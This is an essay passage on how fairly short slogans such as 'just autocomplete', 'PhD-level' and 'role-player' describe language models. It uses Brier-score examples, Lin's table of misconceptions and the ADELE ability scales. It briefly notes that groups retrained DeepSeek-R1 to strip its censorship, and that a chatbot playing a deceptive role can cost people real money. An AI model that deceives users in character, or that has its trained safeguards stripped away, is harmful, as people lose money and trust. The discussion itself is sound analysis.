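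Piper suggests in The Argument that language models are machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will most approve of. This describes post-training better than "autocomplete" does. But someone who heard it might expect little more than flattery, and would have no particular reason to think the machine could repair a crashed video game, as Piper's did.

### Adequate for what?

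Scientists often use models they know are wrong in some respects. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not just by how accurately and completely it represents something. A scientist may even leave out a process she knows is real to find out how much difference it makes. Parker warns that people who think of a whole model as "confirmed" may trust it for purposes it isn't suited to.

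She gives the example of a computer model that predicts how far a hurricane will raise the sea along the American coast. Its makers want it to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. To be adequate for this purpose, it has to work when forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it with their usual method and in their usual circumstances, which include a working power supply and a climate like today's. The same model might be useless to someone else, or for another purpose.

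Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. The same distinction applies to descriptions of AI. Suppose a lawyer hears that a chatbot is autocomplete, checks the cases it has cited and finds that two don't exist. The description helped her that time. But if she also concludes, wrongly, that the chatbot can't find a contradiction between two witness statements, the description isn't a reliable guide to what the chatbot can do across her work.

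Parker's idea can also apply to descriptions. A scientific model may contain useful falsehoods, but a description has to be true because people repeat it as fact. If it is a comparison, the likeness it asserts has to be real. A description is a fair summary, for a particular audience and set of questions, if it is short and true and leads that audience to mostly right expectations about those questions.

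The audience matters because people bring different knowledge to the same words. An engineer who hears "next-token predictor" may think of probabilities, sampling and the amount of text the model can take into account, while her neighbour may think of the word suggestions on his phone.

The person who coins a phrase often can't know who will use it or why. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) raises a related problem in research on microbes, that asking whether data is adequate for a purpose may not be a good way to evaluate it when some people produce the data and others use it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors could hardly have tested "stochastic parrots" in 2021 on the questions people would ask in 2026. But anyone who repeats the phrase today can consider what the listener wants to know. Grice suggests that speakers, who often don't know how a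 listener will use what they say, should include a detail if it would help answer many of the listener's likely questions.

### Scoring a description

Weather forecasters measure the accuracy of their probabilities with the Brier score. For each forecast, they subtract the probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

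We can use the same score to compare descriptions. In the invented example below, three readers estimate the chance that a chatbot will succeed at each of four work tasks. The first knows nothing about the chatbot, the second has heard that it is "just autocomplete", and the third has read a fuller account of what it does well and badly.

| Task | Outcome | No description | "Just autocomplete" | Fuller account |
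| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a contract | Success | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Repair a small program | Success | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Notice a flaw in its own experiment | Failure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Solve a clearly stated physics problem | Success | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.49** | **0.06** |

The reader who heard "just autocomplete" was off by 0.8 on three tasks and by 0.2 on the fourth, so the score is (3 × 0.64 + 0.04)/4 = 0.49. On these tasks, hearing that description was worse than hearing none.

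A reader can do fairly well by knowing only how often the system succeeds. If it succeeds at a share *q* of the tasks and the reader gives every task the same probability *p*, the Brier score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. In the example *q* is 0.75, so a reader who guessed 0.75 every time would score 0.19. To score lower, she has to know which tasks are likely to go wrong. The reader of the fuller account scored 0.06 because it gave her some idea of which tasks those were.

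Other questions can reverse the ranking. Suppose the readers now estimate how likely the chatbot is to answer each of four questions correctly without searching the web. It correctly names the capital of Peru but gets three obscure facts wrong, including a little-known chemist's birthday. The reader who heard "just autocomplete" again guesses 0.2 each time and scores 0.19. The fuller account didn't mention obscure facts, so its reader guesses 0.9 for the capital and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the others, and scores 0.38. The reader with no description still scores 0.25.

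To run this test properly, researchers would choose the tasks in advance and recruit people like the intended audience. They would randomly give each person one of the descriptions or none, collect the estimates, and then run the system on the tasks. Studies described earlier used parts of this design. Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with models' actual answers, but didn't tell participants anything about the models. Hou and her co-authors randomly assigned different wordings, but measured opinions instead of predictions.

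The Brier score also penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. A hospital may care far more about misplaced trust than about a missed opportunity, and would then need a score that gives extra weight to confident predictions of success that turn out wrong.

### Where a slogan goes wrong

It is often possible to spot a likely misunderstanding before testing anyone. Lin traces common misconceptions about language models to four distinctions that people overlook:

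- how developers first train a model, and what the deployed system does
- the whole range of text a model could produce, and the particular answers someone has seen
- what the model's parameters hold, what is in the text it is currently working on, and what the product stores elsewhere
- being able to do a task, and having beliefs or goals of one's own

The table condenses his analysis of six misconceptions, two of which come in opposite versions.

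| Claim | What is true in it | What it confuses | Question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's just autocomplete" | Base models learn to predict the next token | Early training and the deployed system | What changes when the model can use tools? |
| "It's the average of the internet" | Training fits the model to patterns common in its data | The range of possible text and the answers seen | What happens with other prompts or sampling settings? |
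| "It just memorises" | Models sometimes reproduce passages | Kinds of memory | Is this output actually a copy? |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | Parameters stay fixed during use, but a product may store conversations | Kinds of memory | Where does this product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
| "Its safety training is a removable filter" | Some products also have separate filters | Changes to the model and filters around it | What changes without the later training, if the filters stay the same? |
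| "It thinks like a person", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks without a human-like mind | Ability and agency | Which tasks can it do reliably, and what beliefs or goals are we assuming? |

One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Someone who judged the system only by its model's training would have missed most of what it could do.

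Some of the slogans are closer to the truth than the word "misconception" suggests. Lin cites research in which stories written with a language model's help seemed more creative individually but were more alike. "The average of the internet" is therefore a reasonable warning to an editor who expects a hundred chatbot-assisted stories, though it is wrong about what a model can produce with other prompts and settings. Similarly, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids some political subjects partly because of its training and partly because of filters in the official app. Other groups have removed much of this censorship by retraining the model to answer such questions, while keeping its ability to reason.

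Lin's table also can't show how many people make each mistake. The Association for Psychological Science warns people writing scientific papers that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin criticises this warning because he thinks it encourages people to see the models as mere producers of text. But the warning serves its purpose if it leads those writers to check a chatbot's claims against the original research, whatever they think about language models in general.

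### Four descriptions put to the test

These checks combine Lin's distinctions with the definition of a fair summary:

1. Which system is the description about, and is it still true of that system?
2. Who will hear it, and what will they use it to decide?
3. What will it lead them to expect?
4. What happened when people tested the system on such tasks?
5. Would another description of about the same length do better?

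"Autocomplete" literally describes a base model and loosely describes how a deployed system produces text. It is a fair summary for a student deciding whether to look up a reference a chatbot has given her, since she will rightly expect the chatbot to make up some plausible references. But it would mislead a manager who wants to know whether a current system can find a bug, because he would expect far too little. "Autocomplete that can also run and test code" would serve him better.

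"PhD-level" doesn't specify a task, so it is hard to tell whether it is true. People earn a PhD by completing a research project, so a listener may expect the model to have the judgement this takes as well as the knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's physics results would justify the phrase for someone with a precisely stated calculation, but its work for Epoch AI would not justify it for someone who plans to leave the model in charge of an experiment. "Solves expert problems if you state them precisely" is still short and would mislead fewer people.

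In 2023, Simon Willison called ChatGPT a "calculator for words", which gave people a good idea of what to type into it but too much confidence in its answers. The description is also out of date, because many chatbots can now search the web. A person who still refuses to ask them for facts is following advice about chatbots that couldn't search.

People who call a language model a simulator or role-player are trying to avoid treating it as either a parrot or a mind. Lin calls these models simulators of "discourse and task performance". In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A base model can continue text in almost anyone's voice. Post-training and instructions steer it towards one character, usually a helpful assistant.

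Their example is a game of twenty questions. A person will normally pick an object at the start, but a chatbot may never pick one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The role-play description would lead someone to expect this, while "it's like talking to a person" would not. The example fits less well for some newer systems that write private notes before replying, because they can write down an object and keep to it.

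Shanahan and his colleagues also considered a model trained before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022. If it names France as the champions, it is behaving like a program playing a well-informed person of 2021, not like a well-informed person of today. That description is useful to someone who wonders whether the model is lying.

The word "simulator" can mislead someone who wants to know what a system can do, because it may suggest that the results are pretend, like the rain in a simulated storm. A proof written by a simulated mathematician can still be valid. Harm can also be real. Shanahan and his colleagues noted that a person who loses money to a deceptive chatbot will get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. So "role-player" is a fair summary for someone interpreting what a chatbot says about itself, but a poor one for someone deciding whether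 it is safe to give it access to a bank account.

### Measuring abilities instead of naming them

Measurements may help a person predict a system's results on many kinds of task better than any slogan. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) begins with the weakness of average scores. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition, but someone relying on that figure alone would give the easiest problem the same chance of success as the hardest, like the reader who guesses 0.75 for every task.

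Researchers developed 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it requires. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The false-belief test described earlier might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

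Rating the amount of work separately prevents a common error. Suppose a test has ten simple sums, and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will pass about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would think the model was worse at arithmetic than it is.

A language model rates the questions by following written instructions that people can also use. *Scales++* (2025), a later project that uses the ratings to pick smaller sets of test questions, used GPT-4o as the rater. Zhou and his co-authors rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then used the results of 15 models to estimate each model's ability profile, which is its level on every scale.

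The researchers illustrate the method with four abilities. Suppose a system's levels are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Its high level on the third ability doesn't help. In practice, the researchers trained a separate program to predict success from the ratings. It predicted success better than the other methods they tried, especially on new kinds of task.

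The profiles also showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that write out a chain of thought did better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. All 15 models were "autocomplete" in the same sense, so the word hides these differences and couldn't have helped anyone choose between them.

The method assumes that a fairly small set of abilities, chosen in advance, underlies performance on all cognitive tasks. The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, defends choosing the abilities in advance instead of deriving them statistically. Zhou and colleagues object that statistically derived abilities are hard to interpret and depend on which systems and tests the researchers included. But a list chosen in advance may leave out an important ability.

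The questions also came from existing tests, most of which are much shorter than a real job. The scales include critical thinking and knowing what one doesn't know, both of which Astra needed when it mistook its own error for a finding. Good scores on these scales, measured with short questions, might not predict whether a model would notice such an error after hours of work.

Eighteen numbers are too many for a newspaper headline, and a reader can use them only if someone has also rated the task she has in mind. But they can help a writer produce a better short description. If a system's failures mostly come from one or two weaknesses, the writer can name those weaknesses instead of calling the system a parrot or a genius.

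### Rigged questions and missing details

Whoever chooses the questions for a fairness test can influence the result. In the invented example, an enthusiast would choose the work tasks and a critic would choose the memory questions. If they agree to use all eight questions, the fuller account scores 0.22, no description scores 0.25 and "just autocomplete" scores 0.34. "Just autocomplete" does better than the fuller account only if memory questions make up more than about 70 per cent of the total.

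The two sides can then argue about what the audience asks, which is easier to investigate than whether a phrase is fair in general. Researchers could draw the questions at random from real requests, or let each side supply half of them before anyone sees the results. They could also report how the ranking changes with the mix of questions, so a school and a software company can each see the ranking for the questions they care about.

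People may still disagree about which questions matter. Someone may think the public should be asking about AI's effects on jobs even if most people ask it for recipes. A Brier score can't resolve that disagreement. It can only prevent people from presenting a result about recipes as if it were about jobs.

Every short description leaves something out, but an omission makes the description unfair only if it gives the audience wrong expectations about the questions at hand. For example, "steam generator" leaves out the reactor, but that doesn't mislead an engineer choosing a condenser.

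Extra details can also mislead because, as Grice notes, listeners may look for a point in them. If a company says that its chatbot "has read 40,000 medical papers", patients may take this to mean that its advice is safe.

A description should be compared with others of about the same length. A page of careful explanation naturally gives people better expectations than the word "autocomplete", so it is more useful to compare "autocomplete" with another description that would fit in a headline, such as "good at clearly stated problems, bad at noticing its own mistakes".
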